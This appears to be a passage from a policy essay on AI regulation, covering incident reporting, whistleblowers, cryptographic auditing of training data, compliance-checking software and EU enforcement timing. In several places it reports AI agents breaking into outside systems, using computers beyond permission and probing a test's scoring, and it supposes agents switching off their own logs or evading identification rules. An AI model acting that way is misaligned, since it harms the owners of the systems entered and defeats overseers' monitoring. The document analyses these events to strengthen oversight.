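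OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had worked openly since July to understand and fix its models' behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports. The first point has some force, since Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account that puts similar misbehaviour across the leading laboratories at tens of thousands of incidents. Companies that disclose less may attract fewer lawsuits, and if they conclude this from the OpenAI case, they will be less likely to report their own incidents.

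### What the Carnegie report recommends

Six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they know most about the risks, while public bodies check what they say. The report calls this a first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

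Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic about the checking than ARI, which found no systematic way to do it in the law. Events in 2026 support ARI's reading of current law, since the state learned about most of OpenAI's incidents through a subpoena. But the Carnegie report is mainly about what California should build next, and Ziosi and colleagues largely agree with ARI on that.

One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

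The report also raises the question of how officials should sort the incident information they receive. This is the main practical objection to lowering the threshold. Suppose developers had to report 20,000 minor events a year, and an official could assess five a day for 250 working days. The job would take

20,000 / (5 × 250) = 16 officials.

A government could hire enough people to do that, but the teams that exist today are too small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. A sensible compromise would be to ask developers for full reports on serious incidents and a periodic count of near misses in a standard format that software could scan for unusual patterns.

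### Whistleblowers

Employees are well placed to blow the whistle when a company notices an incident and doesn't report it. Whistleblowing helps much less when the company's monitoring missed the incident, because employees don't know about it either.

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers or violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers might be the first to see AI agents using machines they shouldn't, yet fall outside that group.

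California's general employment law protects a wider range of workers if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. But SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also limits whistleblowers' protection. If OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in, an employee who revealed it couldn't cite the company's silence as a violation of SB 53, and would need to point to another law or another danger.

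CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers and a tool that lets anyone complain about a suspected breach. But many of the engineers who would see an incident work in the United States, where European employment protections may do little to help them.

### Victims and outside investigators

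Victims may notice an incident that the developer missed, and they can tell a regulator whether or not the developer does. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. But the victim first has to recognise the event and connect it to an AI company. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, managed this, but the Philadelphia police did not, and the Australian government heard of its breach about three months later.

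Requiring agents to identify themselves when they visit other people's systems would make victims' reports easier to write. This rule would work better for routine visits than for break-ins, since an agent that gets around other restrictions may get around this one too.

Outside investigators found the RubyGems incident, and anyone who had looked at the German wiki could have seen the agents' messages. The Code lists monitoring public forums and software repositories as one way companies may track what their models do, and Hennis observes that such monitoring could have found the wiki activity.

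Outsiders can often show that an incident happened but not why. Hugging Face concluded from its own systems that the agents had been after the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that they mainly seemed to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, and the records needed to settle it belonged to OpenAI.

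Independent discoveries have a further use. They let a regulator estimate how many incidents a developer has missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer's internal list contains 40 incidents, and outsiders find 10 without seeing the list. If 4 of those 10 are on it, the list seems to contain about 40% of all incidents, which suggests a total of

40 / 0.4 = 100.

The estimate assumes that every incident is equally likely to be discovered. But a dramatic break-in is more likely than a quiet one to appear on both lists, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. The regulator would also need to obtain the developer's list, as California did through its investigation, and to have more than a handful of outside discoveries. Even so, the calculation would distinguish a company with few incidents from one with poor monitoring, which a count of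 reports can't do.

Requiring developers to log what their agents do, and to keep the logs for several years, would support all these methods. An investigator could then check when a developer first had evidence of a breach. The logs would need protection against tampering by the agents, which might switch the logging off, as well as by the developer.

### Why aviation and medicine are easier

Reporting systems in other industries also rely on companies to admit mistakes, but seldom on companies alone. When an airliner crashes, passengers' families, air traffic controllers and journalists know within hours, so an airline that failed to notify the authorities would be caught immediately. Investigators can also recover a flight recorder built to survive the crash.

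Near misses in the air are less visible. In the United States, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of them from pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This gives people a reason to reveal events that nobody else would have discovered. AI law offers developers no comparable benefit beyond the EU Code's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

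Medical devices are a closer comparison, because a faulty implant can harm a patient without anyone suspecting the device. American rules therefore require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, and separately require hospitals to report such deaths to the Food and Drug Administration. If a hospital reports a death and the manufacturer doesn't, the agency can tell that a report is missing.

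Even so, doctors and hospitals often fail to make the connection or send the form. The US General Accounting Office found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the regulator, and Congress made hospital reporting compulsory four years later. An AI law could also add a second reporter by requiring organisations that an agent breaks into, or cloud companies whose computers it used, to report the incident as well. They would sometimes miss incidents, as hospitals do, but the developer could no longer assume that an incident would stay hidden if it didn't report it.

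## What makes compliance checkable by machine

A second reporter helps when the regulated company controls the evidence. Another solution is to design the measurement so that the company can't control it. Large American power plants have been monitored this way since 1995, and their system shows what AI law would need before software could check compliance.

### Power plants and Volkswagen

Under the American Acid Rain Program, a power plant must hold a permit, called an allowance, for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Instruments in the smokestack sample the gas at least every 15 minutes. Each day they also measure a gas of known concentration, which reveals any drift in their readings. Once or twice a year, outside testers take readings with separate equipment, and the two sets must generally agree to within 10%. The plant sends its hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency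 (EPA), which publishes them. If an instrument stays broken for long, the plant has to fill the gap with high estimates, so it gains nothing by switching the instrument off. At the end of the year, the EPA compares the plant's emissions with its allowances, and the plant owes a fixed penalty for every excess ton.

This arrangement meets five conditions that an AI duty would also have to meet.

| Condition | At the power plant | What goes wrong in AI law without it |
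|---|---|---|
| The duty is a test with a yes-or-no answer | Tons emitted must not exceed allowances held | The AI Act requires "robust" marks on AI output but gives no figure, so a company can't tell whether 80% detection is enough |
| The event leaves a record | Instruments measure the gas as it leaves | A developer that kept no list of its training data can't show that it left a picture out |
| The company can't quietly alter the record | Daily calibration, outside tests and high estimates for missing hours | A developer can delete entries from its own logs before an inspection |
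| Someone independent can read the record | The EPA receives and publishes the hourly figures | A data broker can report a deletion that nobody outside can confirm |
| The test's error rates are known | Outside testers compare the readings with a second instrument | Membership inference may flag an unused novel, and nobody knows how often it does so on a commercial model |

Some AI duties already meet some of the criteria on the list. For instance, anyone with a browser can see how a website responds to a Global Privacy Control signal, but they can't tell from the response whether the site has stopped selling the data.

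Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official test that seemed to meet all five conditions. American law set a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides, and laboratories measured the exhaust accurately while the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. But Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

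Researchers at West Virginia University showed in 2014 that Volkswagens polluted more on ordinary roads than in the official test, by driving them with portable instruments. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had software that could detect the test and lower emissions during it. The official test failed because the manufacturer could predict it. An audit of an AI developer would have the same weakness if the developer knew which files the auditor would open, or could show the auditor one dataset and train on another.

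### Writing the opt-out as a test

Suppose a law forbids developers to train on works whose owners have opted out. Software can't test that rule until somebody decides what counts as an opt-out, on which date it must exist, and how closely a file must resemble the work. A checkable version might read:

> No item in the training set matches a registered work whose reservation was in force on the day the developer copied the item, unless the developer holds a licence.

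Software could look up the answer to each part if it had a dated opt-out registry and reliable records of licences. The EU has so far only studied such a registry. *Aegon* (2026) proposes a public ledger of AI content licences in which any later change would be visible. The design has no full prototype, and the paper leaves open how to prevent unlicensed training.

The new wording is narrower than the law. A photographer who opted out through robots.txt but never registered has a valid reservation that this test does not cover, so a developer could pass the test and still infringe copyright. The registry could cover more of these reservations by storing dated copies of websites' robots.txt files, at least for pictures on their owners' sites.

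### Sealing the training set

An auditor who inspects a training set in June needs to know that the developer hasn't changed it since January. Cryptographers solve this problem with a hash, a short code that a standard program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. For two almost identical words, the codes begin like this:

```
hello → 2cf24dba...
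Hello → 185f8db3...
```

Changing one letter in a file changes its whole SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The fingerprints in an opt-out registry should instead stay nearly the same when someone resizes or converts a picture. The audit uses fingerprints to find copies, and it uses hashes to show that nobody has altered the records.

A hash tree combines the hashes of a whole collection into one code, called the root. With four pictures, it looks like this:

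```
            root = hash(AB, CD)
    AB = hash(A, B)      CD = hash(C, D)
      A       B            C       D
```

If the developer replaced picture C, the codes C and CD would change, and so would the root. The developer therefore publishes the root before training begins. This commitment ties the developer to one version of the data without revealing it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the developer can later "open" a commitment at chosen positions. To open picture C, the developer hands over the picture, the hash of D and the combined hash AB. The auditor recalculates CD and the root, then compares that root with the published one. In a collection of 5.85 billion pictures, the size of LAION's, opening one picture requires only 33 accompanying hashes, which total about a kilobyte.

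A hash tree can also show that a file is absent. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, every possible hash has one place in the order. The developer opens the entries on either side of that place, and the auditor sees that nothing lies between them. This works only for exact copies, since even a slightly cropped picture has a different hash.

The developer also has to record when it copied each picture, and it could evade an opt-out by backdating the entry. Publishing a new root every month would limit this. If a picture first appeared under the March root, the law could presume that the developer copied it in March, whatever date the developer had entered.

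Computing and publishing these codes needs no new technology. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that issues a signed list of hashes for a model and its training data. The engineer sends the data to a separate platform, which trains the model and signs the list, so a later swap could be detected. So far the prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, which is far less than training a chatbot requires.

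### Checking a sample

Software can compare every fingerprint on the developer's list with every fingerprint in the registry. But the developer made the list and could have entered false fingerprints, so the auditor has to recompute fingerprints from the files themselves. Opening billions of files would be slow and would expose the whole collection, so the auditor checks a random sample.

If a share f of the records violates the rule, n random checks find at least one violation with probability

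**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If a fraction f of the records violate the rule, a check of one randomly chosen record misses with probability 1 − f, and n such checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the records violate the rule, 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor finds a violation about 95% of the time. The total number of records makes almost no difference to this result.

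A 1% violation rate in a collection the size of LAION's would mean 58.5 million pictures. If one picture in 10,000 broke the rule, the developer would have used 585,000 opted-out pictures and would still pass a check of 300 random pictures 97% of the time. The auditor would need to check about 30,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of finding a violation. A sample will almost never include a particular photographer's picture, so the photographer needs a direct search for it.

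The auditor must choose the sample after the developer has published the root, so that the developer doesn't know which files to clean up. Volkswagen's engineers could cheat on emissions tests because they knew the driving sequence when they wrote their software. In *OVIG* (2026), a design for auditing training runs, the developer finishes training and posts its commitments before a random draw decides which stretches of the run the auditors will examine.

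The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the fingerprint software misses half of them, the chance that 300 checks catch a 1% violation rate falls from 95% to 78%. The software can also match innocent pictures. If it does so for one in 1,000, a developer whose training set contains no violations still has a 26% chance of at least one match in 300 checks. A match should therefore lead to an investigation, not an automatic fine.

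### Linking the data to the released model

So far, the audit shows only that the developer possesses a clean dataset. The developer could commit to that dataset and train on another, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in the laboratory than on the road. An attestation, a signed statement about what data or code a computer used, can show that the developer trained on the committed dataset.

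Many modern processors can set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor attests to this area by computing hashes of what it has loaded and signing a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. For training, the report would state that a program with a certain hash read the data under a certain root and produced a model with a certain hash. The auditor would then compare the last hash with that of the released model. According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for auditing banks' lending models, sealed hardware is already the main way industry proves compliance without revealing data.

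*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for safety tests, which are simpler than training. The developer's model and the auditor's questions both enter the sealed area encrypted, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The hardware then signs the score together with hashes of the model, the questions and the test program. The design could also give chatbot users a signed confirmation that each answer came from the model that earned the score. Without this confirmation, outsiders can't identify a commercial model, because they can't download it to compute its hash.

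The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed hardware. Schnabl and colleagues also noted in 2025 that the technology couldn't work across several graphics chips, but developers train large models on thousands of them.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a training run as it happens. A model learns in many small steps, each of which processes a batch of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For every step, the software stores a hash of the batch and compact summaries of the weights before and after. It chains the records together so that a later change to any of them would be detectable. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

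In their experiments, this caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap data in amounts large enough to deliberately corrupt a model. Smaller amounts are harder to catch. By the sampling formula, the software would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one altered step if the developer tampered with 300 steps, but only a 1% chance if it tampered with a single step. A verifier also needs access to the training data to confirm that the developer left a work out, so the method suits a confidential auditor better than the public. The fast version also depends on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with this program, which is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and full control of the computers.

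A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that lets anyone verify a calculation without seeing the private data used in it and without having to trust hardware or a hidden program. A developer could use one to prove that the committed data produced the released model. Such a proof takes seconds or less to verify but a great deal of computing to create.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies these proofs to copyright. Its method can prove that no picture in a hidden training set closely resembles a copyright holder's work. Because it compares visual features, it can catch altered copies that a hash would miss. Auditing a set of about 1,000 flower photographs cost $108. At the same price per picture, checking a single work against a collection the size of LAION's would cost about $600 million, though proof systems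 have become faster since.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that requires less computation. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the model's starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run, it commits to intermediate results, but it has to prove only the pieces that an auditor selects at random. If 1% of the values in a calculation were wrong, a random check of 4,605 values would miss the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Auditors would also install monitors on the network between the developer's computers, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place.

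The four approaches differ widely in cost and in how far anyone has tested them:

| Approach | What the auditor must trust | Reported cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | The chip's manufacturer | $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on similar processors without sealing and $0.12 on a graphics chip | Safety tests on a model with 8 billion parameters |
| Signed record with repeated steps | A protected program on the developer's machines | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Training a model with 2 billion parameters |
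| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | The cryptography | Two to four minutes per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself | Single fine-tuning steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters |
| Proofs of randomly chosen pieces | The cryptography and the network monitors | An estimated 2–10% of the cost of training | No complete test yet |

The third row is about fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained model and takes far less computing than training one from scratch. No approach in the table has covered the full training of a leading model, which has hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

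A $100 million training run would cost $2–10 million more under the estimate in the last row. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation through which a model learns from its errors, at a useful scale. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parts for each word, although leading developers rely on both.

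Trade secrets are another obstacle. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training usually hide the data but reveal the training procedure, which companies often keep secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system to hide most of the procedure too. If that works, developers such as xAI will find it harder to argue that any meaningful check on their training data would expose their methods.

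### What the audit would still miss

Cryptography checks for exact matches, so near-copies are hard to handle. Shen and colleagues suggest that cryptography may work mainly for data with one possible form, such as the times when training took place. Fingerprints can catch a resized photograph, but a paraphrased or translated article may match nothing in the registry.

Undeclared data could enter through another model. A developer could train one model on opted-out works, use it to generate millions of pictures, and train a second model on those pictures alone. The second model would pass an audit of its own training set. A developer could also start from weights already trained on opted-out works. If the developer commits to the starting weights, an auditor can at least ask where they came from, but would also need to audit the earlier model.

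A developer might also hide an entire training run on other computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, record hashes of the training data and count the chip's calculations. If the declared work accounted for all of a chip's calculations, the chip couldn't have taken part in a secret run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification hardware would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

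A published commitment would be useful even without attestation. It would expose developers who carelessly included opted-out works in their declared data. It would also make lying riskier. If a whistleblower or a lawsuit later revealed a training file that was missing from the tree, anyone could see that the developer's list had been incomplete. The photographer would still need such evidence to surface, but the developer could no longer explain it away by revising the list.

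### Legal duties as code

Software can check compliance with opt-outs because, once the law defines what counts as a match, a program can search for one. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are much vaguer. For example, they require "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, and an examination of data for "possible biases". Several research groups have studied whether software can check compliance with such duties.

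*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) is the most concrete attempt so far to make compliance checkable by machine. It sets out 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six groups, covering data records, monitoring of outputs, human oversight, robustness, risk and logging. Software applies the criteria before each release and while the system is running, and files every result under the relevant article of the Act.

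One criterion applies to chatbots that search a collection of documents before answering. The software compares the collection's current hash with its hash at the last risk assessment, and calls for a new assessment if they differ. Paul and Nandy tried this on a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. Its operator had rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks, and the share of test questions on which the chatbot made things up had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had reassessed the chatbot, because the model hadn't changed.

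Human experts had found eight problems with this chatbot and four with a system that writes marketing texts, and the software found all twelve. Reviewing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours examining the failures the software had flagged. Two systems are too few to establish error rates. Paul and Nandy also acknowledge that what counts as a failure depends on their own reading of the Act, whose meaning courts and standards bodies have yet to settle. They wrote for an August 2026 deadline that the EU has since postponed.

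The company being checked also runs the software and supplies the evidence. That is fine for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but a regulator would need some assurance that nobody had edited the inputs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) makes this assurance a requirement of its design and lists it among the unsolved problems.

Marino and Lane believe that modern AI systems change too quickly for human auditors to keep up. Their design has two parts. An "Inspector" examines the system's data, code, models and documents for breaches. A "Mechanic" then repairs any breach, for instance by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, and the Inspector checks again. They suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer kept the Mechanic, which would make the check independent. They haven't built either part. They propose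 testing future versions against a collection of complete AI systems that experts have labelled as compliant or not, but that collection doesn't exist yet either.

The tools companies can use today are much simpler. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, most of which are online questionnaires. Ten covered the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, but only four or five covered each of the detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. None checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, so a company that misunderstood a question or answered misleadingly got a report based on the wrong facts.

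The legal tests in these tools were often too crude. The Act restricts police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, but one checker classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, whoever used it. A chatbot-based checker classified one system as prohibited when the checker ran on an older OpenAI model and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. Tao and colleagues also studied 48 reports from eight of the questionnaires and found that, on average, about 65% of a report's sentences contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is reasonable when the law depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often didn't specify which missing fact would determine the answer. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools can help a company orient itself but may give it a false sense of compliance.

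### Can a threshold capture fairness?

Many lawyers and compliance officers object to turning duties such as fairness and adequate oversight into code. They argue that these duties require judgement about a particular situation, and that a number replaces that judgement with something easier to measure. Companies may then work towards the number, as Volkswagen did with an emissions limit that was already numerical. A vaguer duty gives a company more room to choose a convenient measure.

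Paul and Nandy reply that anyone who decides whether a system passes has to draw a line somewhere, and that an auditor who relies on judgement draws it out of sight. Their software records every threshold and the reason for it, so that others can challenge them. For robustness, the pass mark is

the higher of (the official minimum) and (the level the provider claimed − the drop it tolerates).

Suppose the minimum is 90%, and a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks and allows for a drop of three percentage points. The pass mark is then 92%. If the provider claimed only 91%, the pass mark would be 90%, so a provider can make the test easier by claiming less. The same incentive leads companies to write vague safety frameworks under SB 53. The formula makes the choice visible, but only a demanding official minimum would stop a company from choosing an easy target, and the standards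 that should set that minimum aren't ready.

Fairness is harder to reduce to a number. Paul and Nandy's software sends a chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as the customer's apparent age or income. It then compares the answers on eight features, including how strongly they recommend something and how much they stress caution. In the trial, three features changed with the customer's apparent background, most clearly the emphasis on risk and the strength of the recommendation. These differences are useful evidence of unequal treatment. Paul and Nandy accept that finding no differences would be much weaker evidence of fairness, because the answers could still be biased in ways the software doesn't measure.

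Checking even a duty that sounds statistical can require a choice about what the sample is for. The operator of the advice chatbot had people review 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality. By the sampling formula, if 5% of answers were bad, 59 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points could take about 385. Fifty is slightly too few for the first purpose and far too few for the second, and the Act doesn't specify which purpose human oversight should serve.

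Marino and Lane concede more to the critics. They acknowledge the view that compliance is "not binary", and say they have to assume that software can capture it, in some cases as a plain yes or no. They write that real grey areas, if they exist, would put the value and viability of their approach at risk. One way to limit that risk is to have software check only the parts of a duty that have a definite answer. For human oversight, it could confirm that a reviewer saw a sample of decisions, had the power to reverse them and sometimes did. It couldn't establish whether the reviewer had thought about each case or clicked "approve" to clear the queue, so a regulator would still have to talk to the reviewers and read some of the decisions.

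## Whether law should wait for standards and tools

When nobody can yet check a duty reliably, lawmakers can postpone it or impose it anyway. The EU did both in the summer of 2026. It amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Less than a week after the amendment took effect, the AI Office gained the power to investigate general-purpose AI providers, although many of those providers' duties have no agreed test either.

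### The standards that came late

The high-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and they use vague phrases such as "appropriate levels" of accuracy. Harmonised standards were supposed to turn these phrases into something an engineer could test. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. For hiring software, it might specify which groups of applicants to compare and how many applicants the test needs. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the requirement.

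In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Their experts had started before the Act was final, and standards normally need agreement among national delegations, a public comment period and a vote. The experts also could not simply copy the existing international standards, because those mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act deals with risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

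In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that companies would face needless costs and uncertainty if the rules applied before the standards existed and national authorities were ready to enforce them. The authorities were behind, since only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point by March 2026.

Under the proposal, the rules for stand-alone systems such as hiring software would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. The rules for AI built into regulated products would have started twelve months after that confirmation. If the confirmation never came, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

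Parliament and the member states kept those two final dates but dropped what A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the "readiness-linked stop-the-clock mechanism". Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the rules will therefore apply on those dates whether or not the standards exist. Hiring software got an extra 16 months, and AI in products such as medical devices got an extra year.

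Critics reply that such a delay rewards slow standard-setting. Many of the experts who write the standards come from companies that save money while the duties don't apply. Even if nobody stalls on purpose, a committee under no pressure has less reason to settle its disagreements. The Commission also had an alternative, because the AI Act lets it write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies miss a deadline. That might not have been quick, however, since the Commission has been late with its own guidance on high-risk AI, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still lists several sets of guidelines as due.

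A fixed date removes most of the incentive to be slow, if companies believe the date will hold. They have some reason to doubt it, because the original date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed and then changed.

The extra time should let the AI Office correct its draft form for assessing effects on people's fundamental rights, which certain organisations using high-risk systems will have to fill in from December 2027. Uuk reports that the Office is collecting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and has asked for volunteers to try it out.

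Delay disadvantages people whom the software assesses in the meantime. Discrimination and data protection law still protect a job applicant rejected in 2027, but the Act's logging duty doesn't yet apply. If the software keeps no record of how it ranked the applicants, that record can't be recreated after a standard is adopted.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The postponement did not change the rules for general-purpose AI. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers and evaluate their models, and that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

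The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or hadn't published a training-data summary. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in such matters, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then, but now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

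Besides its complaint and whistleblower tools, the Office opened a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. These companies are useful informants because providers must give them technical documentation, and they notice when it is missing. A new lead scientific adviser supports model testing.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said of the Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore." He also raised the possibility of recalling a model, the Act's strongest measure (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

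So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In November it followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, asking among other things how they had changed their safety practices since their agents' break-ins and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to ensure the requests lead to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also warned that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those claims.

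Some of the procedure is also unfinished. In November the Commission was still consulting on how the AI Office should run cases about AI systems, as opposed to the underlying models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supports most of the draft but asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

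### Inspection as a substitute for detection

A photographer can't tell whether a company's filter removed opted-out pictures, but the AI Office can ask the company for the filter's code, its logs and the list of websites it was supposed to exclude. A false answer is a separate breach, and it may be easier to prove than the original one because a single leaked email could be enough.

Inspection can also make a fine worth fearing. Suppose the AI Office thoroughly inspects six of 30 providers a year, and an inspection uncovers a given breach half the time. A provider in breach then has a 10% chance of being caught that year:

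6/30 × 0.5 = 0.1.

In the first section's example, where breaking the law saved a company €20 million, this would raise the expected fine from €3 million to €30 million, so obeying the law would become the cheaper choice.

If each inspection took four specialists three months, six inspections would take six person-years. Inspecting all 30 providers would take 30 person-years, nearly a year's work for the whole 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described, which also has to test new models. Examining a leading developer's training data would probably take much longer than three months.

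The specialists need to know where a company stores its raw downloads, how to search billions of files and which missing logs are suspicious. They also need lawyers who can defend the findings in court. An enforcement agency without such skills can miss problems, as New York City's did when it overlooked most of those that state auditors found in the same hiring audits.

Even skilled inspectors can examine only the records a company has kept and hasn't altered, so inspection works much better alongside commitments like those described in the previous section. The photographer may also never get an answer, because under the AI Act's preamble the AI Office should check whether a provider has a working copyright policy without examining the training data work by work. An inspection could establish that the filter is defective, but the photographer would still have to sue to find out about a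 particular picture.

### Arguments for putting the law first

Few companies will pay for a tool to check compliance with a duty they don't have, but a coming duty gives them a reason to help build the tool. Cooper traces the IETF's work on a shared opt-out signal partly to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Text watermarking fits the same pattern. OpenAI shelved its watermark before any duty applied, and Anthropic began using one in the month the EU's marking duty took effect.

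In the classic example, Congress ordered car manufacturers in 1970 to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, though no manufacturer knew how. Regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because regulators in 1970 could already measure exhaust and manufacturers lacked a way to clean it. With training data, regulators often have no way to measure compliance.

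Waiting also carries a legal risk because legislators generally can't backdate penalties. If a whistleblower reveals in 2029 what a company did in 2027, a regulator can punish the company only if the conduct was already illegal in 2027. A duty enacted before then could be enforced once the evidence emerged, even if it was unenforceable at first.

In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued for binding law. The coalition argues that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. It wants the government to set enforceable safety standards and require independent audits, with states free to go further.

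### Arguments for putting the tools first

A company under a vague duty has to do something visible, and whatever it does may become the accepted way to comply. A job applicant who reads one of the New York audits based on random scores is worse off than one who finds no audit, because the audit gives them a false reason to trust the software.

Early rules can also lock in a poor technology. If the EU had made one opt-out format compulsory in 2019, it would probably have chosen robots.txt, which doesn't cover copies of a picture on other sites. By now, thousands of companies would have built their systems around it and have reason to resist replacing it.

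Vague duties are hardest on small firms. If working out what a rule means costs €2 million in lawyers and consultants, a company with €10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it, while one with €20 million spends 10%.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, objects to fixed rules because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than law. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," Freedman says in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Freedman wants the government to act without waiting, by letting independent verifiers compete and holding them accountable for real-world results, a model Fathom campaigns for. The model's weakness is that a company choosing among verifiers may prefer a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

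### Starting a duty in stages

Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a partial solution because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use for later rules. New York and Illinois have already followed its example, which spreads its benefits along with any mistakes in the first version.

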